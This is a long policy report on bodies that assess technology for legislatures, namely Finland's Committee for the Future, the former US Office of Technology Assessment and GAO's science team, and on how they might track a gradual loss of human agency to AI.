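The Committee for the Future's *Statement of the Committee TuVL 3/2021 vp* (2021) repeats its earlier warning that a system like GPT-3 could hold millions of conversations at once, for instance on social media, and that people would find it harder to tell when they were talking to a machine. The committee also came close to describing human agency when it wrote that democracy requires everyone to have "the ability and opportunity to outline alternative futures", to be heard on which of these are desirable, and to act to bring them about. To support this, it wanted schools throughout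 the EU to teach pupils to think about the future, and officials and politicians to receive similar training.

The statement also has a section on the "power to define futures", where the members worried that Finland might get its scenarios, and even its whole policy on the future, from the EU and bypass its own foresight system. They did not raise the same concern about AI companies, and they asked the EU to fund a broad programme to develop AI methods for foresight.

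Five years later, the committee's questions were more pointed. For the 2026 hearings, members asked how AI might influence people's thinking and what would follow from the spread of agents, AI systems that can act with some independence. Experts told them that a short conversation with a chatbot can persuade a voter to switch candidates, especially if the chatbot is polite. They also described software that models how groups react, which could automate persuasion and tailor it to individuals. AI systems might also produce research faster than people could verify it.

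The experts asked who would answer for a decision that an AI agent makes on its own: the manufacturer, the firm that builds the agent into a service, or the user. One expert submission described a 2035 scenario in which companies and public authorities depend on long chains of AI suppliers. If a few large firms dominated those chains, a fault, software update or business decision at one supplier could affect hundreds of processes in several sectors at once.

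The committee had also asked about young people's jobs. An expert reported that early-career employment had fallen 16% in the American occupations most exposed to AI, but found no such effect in Finland or Denmark. This is possibly because Finnish firms have been slower to adopt AI. The danger is that AI takes over the routine tasks beginners use to learn a trade. Members discussed whether pay might fall behind productivity, as it did in Britain during the industrial revolution.

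These hearings covered parts of the economy, culture and government, the three areas that Kulveit and colleagues want someone to watch together. Few bodies could have done this without exceeding their remit. But most of the evidence was about what AI might do. An overseer would also need to know what Finnish ministries, courts and companies have already delegated to AI, and how often people overrule it. Parliament's demand for preparedness does not require the government to collect these figures.

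### The radical technologies studies

The committee is also responsible for technology assessment in the Eduskunta and belongs to EPTA, the European network for this work. Its best-known contribution is a series of studies of radical technologies, meaning those that could change the world. The first came out in 2013 and another in 2018. *Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, 2026) updates the series and covers 100 technologies, in 12 groups, and their possible effects on 20 areas of society by 2045.

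The method is called the Radical Technology Inquirer. In outline, the researchers look for new capabilities that could remove a technical, economic, institutional or operational obstacle in several parts of society at once. They bundle related technologies around each capability, collect published evidence, and score how mature each bundle is. They then score each bundle's likely impact on each of the 20 areas, using written criteria and a standard description of every area. With 100 technologies and 20 areas, the grid has 2,000 combinations.

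The areas are broad functions such as transport, health care and acquiring information. For each, the researchers describe the dominant way of doing things today and the alternatives that new technology might strengthen. Readers can therefore look up which areas a technology might affect, or which technologies might change an area such as health care.

Björkroth and colleagues used generative AI to help produce the 2026 edition, and wanted to find out how far it could support the whole process if they set explicit limits on the analysis. The evidence fills more than 2,000 pages of appendices, which they designed mainly for AI systems to read. The files come with instructions for loading them into a chatbot, and Risto Linturi, one of the researchers, built a version of ChatGPT that answers questions about the study. The team cautions that the quality of the answers depends on the model, even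 with identical data and instructions.

AI's effect on decision-making belongs mainly in the area the researchers call power structures. Including that area was a good choice, because a study of technology could easily have covered only industries and services. But the scores reflect what a technology could do over twenty years. A high score for AI under power structures would be a reason to start monitoring its effect on decision-making, but parliament couldn't use the score to determine how many decisions people had already given up.

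The study is also a small case of delegation. An MP who asks the chatbot what matters most in 2,000 pages is relying on it to choose, and few MPs will have time to check its choices. By Sienicki and Sienicki's standard, nobody need lose their agency as a result, because the sources and scoring criteria are public and people can challenge them. Publishing them protects agency only if somebody uses them to check the chatbot's choices.

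In 2020 the committee commissioned a study of whether earlier foresight reports had anticipated events such as pandemics and large data breaches. Many had, but the knowledge had not reached the people who could have used it, or had not led them to act. Koskimaa and Raunio's interviewees described a similar problem with the committee's own reports. They praised the quality of the reports but said that these rarely attract much attention in parliament, because they are long, detailed and hard to connect to whatever MPs are voting on.

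### What the committee has influenced

For their 2020 article, Koskimaa and Raunio analysed the committee's documents and interviewed 14 current and former members, chairs and senior officials. They found that the committee had little direct effect on legislation and that its influence was mostly indirect. Members take what they learn to other committees, and ministry officials read the reports, probably more than MPs do. Interviewees said ideas from reports on welfare reform, digital education and population had later appeared in government programmes.

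These interviewees knew the committee well, but nearly all had worked in it or alongside it in parliament, and people tend to think well of work they took part in. Ideas about population or digital education could also have reached a government programme in many other ways.

The careers of former members are easier to verify. Four of the six prime ministers appointed between 2000 and the time of the study had served on the committee. Juha Sipilä pursued themes in office that he had worked on there. Jyrki Katainen, who once chaired it, said his two terms had "left a powerful mark" on how he saw society's problems, though he was speaking at the committee's 25th anniversary ball, where praise was to be expected. Ambitious MPs with broad interests may also be more likely to join, which could explain why so many prime ministers had been members. Still, an overseer of human agency would benefit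 from explaining the problem to future prime ministers before they take office.

In *A More Future-Oriented Legislature?*, Hanretty and Koskimaa (2025) measured the committee's effect on its members without asking them about it. They estimated how much MPs talked about the future in the full chamber and compared the same MPs before, during and after their time on the committee. This largely deals with the objection that the committee attracts MPs who already think ahead. Membership had a small effect of about one extra sentence about the future in every 300. Talking more about the future doesn't necessarily change how MPs vote.

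In a later article based on 18 interviews, Koskimaa and Raunio (2024, *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking*) identified three ways such a committee could matter apart from changing particular laws. It brings more people and organisations into the country's foresight work, makes the government explain its long-term thinking in public, and gives citizens a way to take part. In 2013, for example, the committee used an online platform to collect the public's ideas for a law on off-road traffic. Koskimaa and Raunio think Finland's foresight system would probably not have become so well established without the committee, but they describe its direct effects on policy as "selective at best".

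### Agreement and survival

The committee has lasted more than thirty years and has inspired similar committees in several other parliaments. The Eduskunta could abolish it just by changing its own rules of procedure, but nobody has a strong reason to try, because the committee costs little, brings the Eduskunta international prestige, and threatens no minister, party or other committee. Koskimaa and Raunio write that one could see it as a "harmless sideshow", and that its harmlessness has helped it survive.

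A 2023 article compared ten parliamentary bodies for the future with three that had closed, and concluded that it is hard for such a body to have political influence and also last a long time. Members can set party discipline aside largely because their decisions have little effect. A committee that took on the most disputed questions would probably divide into government and opposition, as other committees do.

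This is a weakness, but the alternative may be worse. One interviewee said that new governments in Sweden, where ministers control foresight, have usually stopped their predecessors' projects. Finland's committee has continued its foresight work through successive governments, and an overseer looking for a slow loss of human agency would need that continuity. Agreement also lets MPs discuss a problem before their parties have taken positions on it. They could do this with delegation to AI now, while it still looks like a technical matter. Once it affects jobs, taxes and the cost of public services, it will become an election issue, and the committee will find it much harder to agree.

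The proposed law on responsibility to later generations will test how far that agreement extends. The committee proposed it in April 2026 to restore young people's faith in the future and strengthen the basic rights of those not yet born, and parliament included it among the eight demands. The committee later endorsed a draft and said it hoped an MP would introduce it. According to the School of International Futures (SOIF), which campaigns for such measures, all the parties on the committee prepared a motion, which 125 of a possible 178 MPs signed. SOIF expects the proposal to become law under the next government.

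That may be optimistic. Motions from individual MPs seldom succeed in any parliament, and Paloheimo's constitutional amendment was not adopted despite its 167 signatures. Experts also warned the committee that a law with weak duties could be merely symbolic. Some thought parliament should keep a role in applying the law, because a single authority or court might take a one-sided view of what later generations need. The law would give the committee's concerns a legal basis for the first time, but the similar duty in Wales has proved hard to enforce.

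## What did the US Office of Technology Assessment do, and why did Congress close it?

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied new technologies for the US Congress from 1974 to 1995. It was much larger than the Welsh Commissioner's office or Finland's committee, with 143 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million a year by the end. Congress closed it even though members of both parties praised its work.

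### A source of advice that Congress controlled

In the 1960s members of Congress had to vote on spacecraft, missiles and supersonic airliners, but most of the government's experts worked for the president. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often took advice on a programme from the scientists who had thought of it and would spend the money. Emilio Daddario, who chaired a House subcommittee on science, also worried about pollution and other side effects of technology, and wanted an office to spot them early. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that Daddario's idea became law mainly because Congress wanted experts of its own.

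Some people doubted that such an office could work. The economist Larry Ruff told the subcommittee that societies are too complex for any committee to work out how a technology affects them, even in hindsight, and that charging polluters would do more good. Industry critics called the idea "technology arrestment". Supporters replied that the office would inform Congress, not regulate or make policy. The original bill let the president appoint part of the office's board, but Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, persuaded the House to reserve the seats for members of Congress. The House passed the amended bill by 256 votes to 118, and President Nixon signed it in October 1972.

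Under the Technology Assessment Act, OTA's basic job was to give Congress "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. These could be physical, biological, economic, social or political. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) explains, the Act divided responsibility as follows:

- The Technology Assessment Board set policy. It had six senators and six members of the House, half of them from each party, and the chair alternated between the two chambers.
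- The director ran the office and hired its staff. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss them sooner.
- The Technology Assessment Advisory Council advised the board on request. It had ten members from outside government, plus the heads of Congress's audit body (GAO) and its research service.

A study could begin only if a committee chair or the board asked for it, or if the director proposed it in consultation with the board. Federal departments had to give OTA the information it requested, and the board could vote to subpoena witnesses and documents. Formally, these powers went further than those of a section 20 review in Wales, which cannot compel companies to give evidence. But the parties had equal numbers on the board, so a majority for a subpoena would have needed votes from both.

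### From early warning to answering requests

Daddario became OTA's first director, but the board soon gave up his idea of an office that would monitor technology and warn of dangers. When the board first met jointly with the advisory council, council members began suggesting subjects to study. Charles Mosher, the board's vice-chairman, told them that Congress would "immediately rebel" at any sign that OTA was making policy. The board then approved OTA's first study, on generic drugs, without waiting a month for the council to meet. The council's chairman resigned in 1975.

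The next director, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of priorities for study. The board disliked this independence, and he lasted about a year. John Gibbons, a physicist who took over in 1979 and stayed for 14 years, surveyed committees annually about their needs and kept OTA from taking sides. This earned the office a good reputation, but Kunkle concludes that it never became the early-warning body that Daddario had wanted.

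An overseer of human agency would face the same difficulty. Committees mostly ask about matters already on their agenda, but a slow loss of human influence to AI would involve many committees and might be urgent for none. OTA also tended to study one technology or sector at a time. Richard Sclove, a critic quoted by the Congressional Research Service, faulted it for missing social effects that arise when seemingly unrelated technologies interact. These resemble the cross-system effects that Kulveit and colleagues want someone to track.

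### One study from start to finish

The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987) examines employers' use of computers to monitor office workers. The House Committee on Government Operations and a House subcommittee on civil and constitutional rights requested the study. After such a request, OTA's staff would write a proposal, and work could start once the board approved it.

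OTA recruited an advisory panel under Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University. Its members included people from IBM, the American Civil Liberties Union, a federal employees' union and 9 to 5, an association of working women. A project team of six did much of the research and writing and hired outside specialists. One group of contractors, led by Alan Westin of the Educational Fund for Individual Rights, supplied site visits and interviews covering 110 public and private offices. About 50 other people from unions, companies, universities and government agencies reviewed or contributed to the work.

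The panel criticised the work but did not have to endorse the result, for which OTA took full responsibility. Employers and unions could therefore both take part without first agreeing on what Congress should do. OTA did not have to choose between them either, because its rules forbade it to recommend a single policy (Leary 1995, *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*). It had to set out several options and the likely consequences of each.

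A full assessment normally took 18 months to two years and could fill hundreds of pages. OTA started about 20 a year and had up to 60 projects under way at once, according to *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995), a tribute by a Republican congressman who sat on its board. At that rate, its final budget came to roughly $1 million for each new project. In some years as many as 1,500 outsiders advised on the work. By the time it closed, OTA had produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings.

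### What OTA found about monitoring at work

Two years earlier, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985) had examined how computers were changing the workplaces of about 45 million Americans. OTA thought that the mainframes of the 1950s and 1960s had probably encouraged central control and assembly-line routines. The newer networks could support either that arrangement or more varied jobs, depending largely on how managers chose to use them.

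*The Electronic Supervisor* looked at one of these choices. Employers were already judging four to six million office workers at least partly on figures that computers collected, such as keystrokes, time per transaction, and number and length of breaks. Managers used the figures to plan staffing and find bottlenecks. Some employees thought the figures were fairer than a supervisor's opinion. Workers were most likely to object when employers introduced monitoring without consulting them, set standards that seemed unfair, or used the records to punish people.

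OTA was careful about claims that monitoring made people ill. Several studies had found more stress among monitored workers, but none had separated the effects of monitoring from other causes. For example, the computer that timed telephone operators' calls also put through the next call as soon as a line was free. The operators' strain could have come from being watched, from having no control over the pace, or both.

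The report also covers who decides how people work, which is relevant to human agency. OTA traced monitoring back to the factory system and to Frederick Taylor's "scientific management". Taylor wanted managers to study each job in detail and work out the best way to do it, which left workers to follow instructions. Computers let managers extend this control to the office. To judge whether a monitoring system was fair, OTA considered whether workers understood it, could contest or correct its records, and had taken part in designing it. A public body could ask the same questions about an AI system today.

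Few American workers had such a say. The law did not require monitoring to be fair, and fewer than one in five office workers belonged to a union. In Norway, Sweden and West Germany, where employees had more power over workplace decisions, employers generally used electronic monitoring to measure groups rather than individuals. Similar technology left people with more or less control depending on each country's institutions. An overseer would learn more from this comparison than from a count of each country's computers.

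OTA gave Congress three options:

| Option | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Take no federal action for now | Employers and unions know their own workplaces, and low morale and high staff turnover may deter harsh monitoring | Most monitored workers have no union, and some employers save money from high turnover |
| Find out whether monitoring harms health, and legislate if it does | Protecting health involves the fewest value judgements | Researchers would first have to separate monitoring from other causes of stress |
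| Fill gaps in the law, through general rights at work or rules for particular practices | Workers have little basis for a lawsuit, but could gain a right to see and correct their records | Monitoring is too narrow a basis for general rights, and separate rules would produce a patchwork |

The study attracted some attention. The Christian Science Monitor's *Growing concern about privacy on the job* quoted Don Edwards, a Democratic congressman known for defending privacy, who thought intrusion at work was "almost out of control". Senators Paul Simon and Paul Wellstone later sponsored the Privacy for Consumers and Workers Act. At a Senate hearing on the bill, Simon cited OTA's study and stressed that employers could go on monitoring staff as long as they gave notice. This modest bill never became law.

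Much later, the UC Berkeley Labor Center's *35 Years Under Electronic Monitoring and Still Waiting for Worker Rights* reviewed the research done since 1987 and concluded that electronic performance monitoring does increase stress. The review also says OTA recommended a "wait and see" approach, when this was only one of the three options. OTA avoided a fight by refusing to recommend anything, but this also made its position easier to misremember. It had noticed the problem while monitoring still affected a small part of the workforce, but nobody in Congress had to respond.

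Other studies had clearer effects. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican on OTA's board, said it had saved $368 million on computers for the Social Security Administration and had helped to save $60 billion by questioning a synthetic fuels programme. He also credited its work on pneumonia vaccines and cervical smear tests with changes to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people. Grassley was trying to keep OTA open at the time, and it would be hard to separate its part in these decisions from everyone else's. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* claims more modestly that a report occasionally had a clear impact in Congress.

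### The row over missile defence

OTA's careful neutrality did not always protect it. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative ("Star Wars"), a plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The next year OTA published a background paper by Ashton Carter, who later became Secretary of Defense, on using directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, for missile defence in space. Carter doubted that the technology could do what the administration hoped.

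The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the programme and of disclosing sensitive information. Experts from the missile-defence programme and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory also questioned the paper's accuracy. Gibbons asked three analysts to review the paper. They commended Carter's work and advised against withdrawing it. Heritage replied that the analysts were unsympathetic to missile defence. According to Kunkle, the charges about sensitive information proved unfounded, but the hostility lasted. In 1988 the Republican senator Jesse Helms was still calling OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted".

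Kunkle thinks OTA mostly avoided contentious subjects after this. Houghton remembered it differently and pointed to debates on North American free trade and Oregon's Medicaid programme, in which both sides had cited OTA. But in these debates OTA could give each side something useful. On missile defence, the main question was whether the system would work, and an honest answer was bound to anger either its supporters or its opponents. An office reporting that people were losing influence to AI would often face the same problem, since some companies and officials would benefit from the change.

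### How Congress closed OTA

Republicans won the House in November 1994 for the first time in 40 years. In their platform, the Contract with America, they had promised to cut committee staff by a third. According to *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman, 2020), the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, wanted to abolish one of Congress's own agencies so that Republicans would have the moral authority to make deeper cuts elsewhere. In March 1995, the American Institute of Physics reported in *On the Edge* (1995) that leaders wanted to cut $200 million from Congress's $2.4 billion budget. OTA received less than 1% of that budget, but closing it would provide about a ninth of the cut.

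Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, complained that reports often came out after members had already written the legislation. Roger Herdman, OTA's last director, admitted to Leary that this sometimes happened. He said his staff could publish shorter interim reports or testify at hearings while a study was under way. This could give committees some help sooner, but a two-year study was still too slow for a bill due the next month.

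Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's budget, said OTA duplicated the work of GAO and the research service, although he admitted it had done a good job. Senator Connie Mack, who led the effort to close it, added that private organisations such as the National Academy of Sciences could take over. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, answered that GAO employed auditors and accountants, that the research service was busy with members' requests, and that both were likely to face cuts too. The National Academies also tend to seek agreement on what Congress should do, whereas OTA left the choice to members.

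Some Republicans thought OTA was biased. Besides the missile-defence studies, they could point to its early years, when Senator Ted Kennedy chaired the board and critics said the studies followed his interests and opinions. Defenders replied that the board now gave the parties equal power and that both sides quoted OTA's reports. Several Republicans were among the defenders. Amo Houghton called OTA an "honest broker", and Senators Grassley and Ted Stevens, who had both served on the board, defended it in the Senate.

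Congress came fairly close to saving OTA. *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), from COSSA, an association of social science organisations, reports that the House voted to move OTA's work to the research service with a budget of $15 million. The Librarian of Congress, whose library houses the service, opposed the transfer, and a Senate committee said it would harm the service. On 20 July the Senate rejected a separate attempt to keep OTA by 54 votes to 45. Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on a single bill. Sternberg's *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters* reports that on 27 July they agreed to end OTA's funding, accepting the view of Harry Reid, a Democratic senator, that it was "a luxury".

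OTA closed on 29 September 1995 (Office of Technology Assessment, 1996). Most of the staff had stayed on to finish their work, and they expected to publish 60 to 65 reports that year, more than usual.

### Neutrality, partisanship or a symbolic cut?

Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* attributes OTA's neutrality to the structure of Congress. An adviser to the president can choose a side, because the president is the only client. OTA worked for two parties, two chambers and dozens of committees, any of which might later influence its budget, so it stayed neutral to survive. This worked well for years, and in 1991 a joint project of two think tanks, one conservative and one centrist, found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible. But as Gibbons told Leary, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," and few people were willing to fight for an office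 that did not help them win arguments.

The record partly supports Bimber. Many of OTA's best-known Republican defenders had served on its board and seen its work closely, but only 31 members of Congress served on the board in more than 20 years. Most other members could not request a study, and the many members and committee chairs who gained power in 1995 barely knew the office. On the other hand, 45 senators voted to keep OTA, and the House tried to preserve its work. Many members were sympathetic to OTA, but few would give up anything else to save it.

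Neutrality alone cannot explain why Congress closed OTA rather than another agency. GAO, the research service and the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost, are also meant to be neutral. GAO lost almost 20% of its staff between 1994 and 1996, and the research service almost 13%, but all three agencies survived. Congress used them constantly, for audits, answers to members' questions and cost estimates, but it could pass every bill without an OTA report, even if some bills were worse as a result. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) quotes Bimber's observation that OTA's role was less formal and less established than that of the other agencies.

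A less neutral OTA seems unlikely to have survived on one party's support, although the article in Cato Unbound suggests it might have. Petersen nearly ended OTA by trying to choose its subjects. In 1995 the new Republican majority stopped public funding for the Democratic Study Group, which did research for liberal House Democrats and had the party's support. If OTA had depended on Democrats, Republicans would have had a better reason to close it. OTA might have done better by providing something that members of both parties needed every week.

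Partisanship probably made OTA an easier target, especially among Republicans who remembered the missile-defence papers. But it had survived the dispute over them while Reagan was president, and in 1995 several Republicans defended it while Reid, a Democrat, helped to close it. Graves and Schuman think the wish for a symbolic cut mattered far more. They cite a Heritage Foundation witness who told Congress that year that OTA did "good work and useful work" and could be a model for other agencies, but should close so that Republicans could justify larger cuts. He probably would not have recommended it as a model if bias had been the main reason for closing it.

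The promise to cut Congress's own spending explains why OTA closed in 1995, but Congress could have kept that promise by making the same small cut to every agency. OTA was small enough to abolish without disrupting Congress, and abolishing a whole agency would attract more notice than trimming several. OTA's neutrality also left its supporters with little they could threaten or offer to protect it. Better reports would probably not have saved it, since even the people closing it often praised the reports it had produced.

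Congress never repealed the Technology Assessment Act, so it could reopen OTA by appointing a new board and funding the office. The House tried to provide $6 million in 2019, but the final spending law left the money out. The Act still provides for a director, a bipartisan board and the power to demand documents, though nobody has served as director or on the board since the 1990s.

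## Who assesses technology for the US Congress now?

Congress's audit body, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has taken over technology assessment from OTA. Congress ordered a pilot programme in 2002. The Congressional Research Service counted 16 GAO assessments between then and 2019, fewer than OTA used to start in a single year.

A spending law then directed GAO to do more, and in January 2019 GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. The team started with 49 people, according to *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise* (Behrens, 2019). GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 for 2025, although Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* puts the team only at "more than 100". The team is therefore about as large as OTA was when it closed, but it also audits federal science programmes.

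Between 2019 and February 2025 the team published:

- 32 technology assessments, including two on generative AI in 2024
- 53 "Spotlights", which explain a technology in two pages and take about three months
- 67 audits of federal science and technology programmes

The team also gives informal advice, sometimes within 24 hours. In 2023 and 2024, GAO's experts commented on 17 draft bills and other texts to help with AI legislation. Such advice can reach a committee in time to affect a bill, whereas OTA's long studies sometimes came too late.

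Unlike OTA, GAO also takes requests from individual members of Congress, and it often starts technology assessments itself. In 2023, for example, it published one on fusion energy that it expected to interest four committees and eight other members. In November 2024, it published its first report on technologies that might matter in the longer term. GAO could therefore start a study of a slow change that no committee had noticed, although it gives legal mandates and congressional requests priority over audits it starts itself.

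### An auditor's habits

Critics doubt that one organisation can both audit agencies and assess technology well. An auditor checks what an agency has done against a standard, while someone assessing a technology has to work out what it might do and compare possible responses, often with little evidence. Senator Grassley made this argument in 1995, when he was trying to save OTA. He pointed out that 4% of GAO's staff had doctorates, compared with 58% of OTA's (Duffany, 2025, *Bring back the OTA*).

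The National Academy of Public Administration's *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019), a review ordered by Congress, reports that many people raised the same concern. GAO officials replied that their agency had changed its work before. It began in 1921 by checking payment vouchers, moved into evaluating whole programmes in the early 1970s, and later built models of the government's long-term finances. By 2019, 48% of its technology assessment staff had doctorates in science or technology.

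The Academy's interviewees also worried that GAO would take people off assessments whenever it needed them for an audit. GAO acknowledged the danger and promised to give assessments priority. Its 2019 plan, summarised in the Benton Institute's *GAO Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Team*, included staff who would work mainly on assessments and separate standards for that work. The interviewees disagreed about whether GAO's assessments were as deep as OTA's, and the Academy found no agreed way to measure depth.

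One advantage of audits over assessments is that GAO can recommend changes to a particular agency and check whether it has made them. In an assessment, GAO sets out policy options, much as OTA did. The team's 67 audits contained 210 recommendations. Agencies agreed with 194 and had carried out 94 by early 2025, though they had had little time to respond to the 23 audits from fiscal year 2024.

### What GAO found about generative AI

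GAO's main study of how AI affects people is *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers the environmental and human effects of generative AI. Senators Ed Markey and Gary Peters had requested it nearly two years earlier, according to *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts* (2025), from Markey's office. By the time the study came out, companies had replaced the models that were current when the senators requested it.

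GAO highlighted five risks to people, which MeriTalk, a publication that covers government technology, lists as lack of accountability, unintentional bias, unsafe systems, cybersecurity and lack of data privacy. Loss of human control over decisions is not among them. Lack of accountability is the closest, because it is hard for people to contest a decision that no one is responsible for. But even if every AI system in a ministry had a named official responsible for it, the public might still have little influence over what the ministry did. GAO also noted that generative AI could replace workers, but did not treat this as a loss of political or economic influence.

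The study mainly concluded that the risks are hard to judge, partly because the technology changes quickly and partly because private developers keep key technical information to themselves. GAO's options for environmental effects included better data collection and reporting, so that policymakers could find out how much energy and water AI uses. Its three options for human effects were to continue with current policies, encourage organisations to use existing guidelines for managing AI's risks, or share good practice and set standards. None was to collect better data. Kulveit and colleagues ask for measurement first, and without it Congress would have little way of knowing whether people were losing influence.

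GAO has looked more closely at AI inside the government. Since 2018 it has published more than 60 audits on federal use of AI and AI's wider effects on society. In a 2025 review of generative AI, GAO categorized the difficulties that 12 agencies had reported. Such a review can show what makes AI hard for agencies to use. To learn about human agency, GAO would also have to ask which decisions they had handed over to AI and whether staff could still overrule the results.

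### Strengthen GAO or revive OTA?

The National Academy of Public Administration compared three ways to improve the advice Congress receives: strengthen GAO and the research service, create a new agency like OTA, or strengthen the existing agencies and add a small office under a congressional science adviser. It interviewed 127 people and judged each option by how well it would meet Congress's needs, how hard it would be to set up, and how likely it was to last.

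The National Academy of Public Administration recommended the adviser. *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office* (Thomas, 2019) reports that the Academy's reviewers thought a new OTA would be useful but difficult to establish, and vulnerable to the kind of politics that had closed the old one. They also thought Congress had too few staff with the time and knowledge to use the advice it already received. During the review itself, some congressional staff said they were too busy for an interview, and the only sitting member of Congress who spoke to the reviewers was Bill Foster, a physicist. The adviser would help committees hire experts who could read a technical report and put it to use.

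Foster and his fellow Democrat Mark Takano want OTA back. Takano's deputy chief of staff, Yuri Beckelman, said at the launch of the Academy's report that a lone adviser would be much harder to defend than an office with a bipartisan board, whose members would stand up for it. OTA's board members defended it in 1995, but there were too few of them to save it.

Takano and another Democrat, Sean Casten, summed up their case in an article that Behrens quotes: "CRS [the Congressional Research Service] summarizes; GAO evaluates; and the OTA anticipates." This overstates how much OTA anticipated, since it mostly answered committees' requests. GAO now also does some anticipating, through its long-term reports and the assessments it starts on its own initiative. A stronger argument for a separate office is that its staff would have no audits to do.

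Cost is another obstacle. OTA's last budget was about $45 million in today's money, but Zach Graves, who has long argued for reviving the office, told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million a year. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called GAO's team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA.

Support in Congress for reviving OTA has shrunk. Takano's bill to rename and update the office had 51 co-sponsors in the Congress of 2019–2020, one of them a Republican, then 31 in the next Congress and 11 in the one after that. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats signed a letter asking for $6 million to restart OTA. No Republican signed, and Thom Tillis, the Republican senator who had twice sponsored a similar bill, did not plan to do so again. Duffany reported late that year that OTA's funding was still zero. Foster and Takano's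 office said they would try again.

### The threat to GAO

The Academy preferred existing agencies partly because they seemed safer. But in June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49% cut to GAO's budget, according to CSRL's *OTA*, a page by a group that campaigns for OTA's return. Gene Dodaro, then the head of GAO, warned that he would have to cut staff by 63%. GAO would stop the work that committees had requested, end all technical assistance and invest less in science and technology.

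The Senate did not agree. Its appropriations committee voted for $812 million, almost exactly what GAO had received for 2025, although Dodaro had asked for $933 million (MeriTalk). The spending law enacted on 12 November 2025 kept GAO at about that level, $811.9 million according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the 2026 bill. A frozen budget buys less each year, and Daniel Schuman, who wrote a study of OTA with Graves, had warned that GAO would have to lose staff even if Congress left its funding unchanged.

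In May 2026 the House committee again proposed cutting GAO's budget, this time by 25%. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) records that members rejected an amendment to give GAO more money by 33 votes to 27. They also voted to keep a requirement that GAO get Congress's permission before suing the government over money the president withholds. In November, Senate Republicans published a draft with $860 million for GAO and without that requirement. Heller's *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (2026) reported that temporary funding would run out on 11 December and that GAO had been without a permanent head since Dodaro retired in 2025.

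As Heller explains, GAO had accused the White House of breaking budget laws, and the White House's budget office said GAO had no authority over it. None of this was about technology assessment. OTA made enemies through its own studies, but GAO's technology team could lose much of its money over something other auditors wrote. However, Congress would find GAO much harder to do without than OTA.

### Two draft laws from 2026

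In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology published two draft laws, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* and the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*, which together resemble the Academy's proposal.

| | Tech FUTURES Act | Tech CONNECT Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it would create | A permanent place in law for GAO's existing team, subject to renewal after ten years | An Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor |
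| Who would choose its head | The head of GAO, after consulting committees | The Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore, from six staff of GAO's team and the research service |
| Who could ask for work | Any committee or member; the director could also start studies | Any committee or member |
| Information | No new powers | Federal agencies would have to supply what the adviser requested, unless a law forbade it |
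| Protection | "Complete research independence" and a separate line in GAO's budget request | A five-year term, but either chamber could vote to remove the adviser |

Neither text had a sponsor or a bill number when the commission released it, so no member of Congress had introduced either one by then. That could change quickly, because four members of Congress sit on the commission, and in June 2024 they introduced its first three drafts as bills, according to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Building Momentum* (2024).

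The Tech FUTURES Act would make the team harder for a future head of GAO to close or interfere with. But it would authorise only $13.4 million a year, less than Google spent on lobbying in 2025. That is under $80,000 for each member of a team of 175, so GAO would probably have to keep paying much of the cost from its general budget. With a separate budget line, Congress could also see exactly how much it would save by cutting the team.

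The adviser in the Tech CONNECT Act would be less prominent than the Academy intended. The Academy had in mind an eminent scientist whom other experts would respect, but the draft limits the choice to current staff of two agencies. The adviser would also have to hold monthly briefings with contributions from technology industry leaders. Congress already gets many briefings from AI companies, and according to Transformer the messages in those briefings suit the companies' interests.

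### Asking GAO about human agency

A member of Congress who wanted a study of human agency could ask GAO for one now, without waiting for either draft to become law. GAO says it had responded to every congressional request on science and technology up to February 2025. But it has to prioritise requests, so a committee's request would be more likely to be taken up than a single member's, and a study ordered by law would be more likely still. The research service could reply within days or weeks, but it would mostly summarise existing findings.

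A full technology assessment would probably take GAO one to two years. GAO could consult economists, lawyers and AI researchers, and cover the economy, culture and government together. The assessment would depend on what AI companies chose to disclose, as the generative AI study did. GAO would publish it with several policy options, probably including doing nothing. The committee might hold a hearing, but Congress would not have to act on any of the options.

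If the same committee asked for an audit of federal agencies, GAO could find out which decisions they had delegated to AI, how often officials overruled it, and whether the agencies could still do the work without it. GAO could then recommend changes to each agency and follow up on them. It already reviews NASA's major projects every year, so it could repeat such an audit and build the long series of comparable figures that Wales and Finland lack. The audit would not cover companies' own use of AI, and a hostile Congress could stop paying for it before GAO had enough figures to identify a trend.

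## What have Europe's parliamentary technology assessment offices said about AI, and with what effect?

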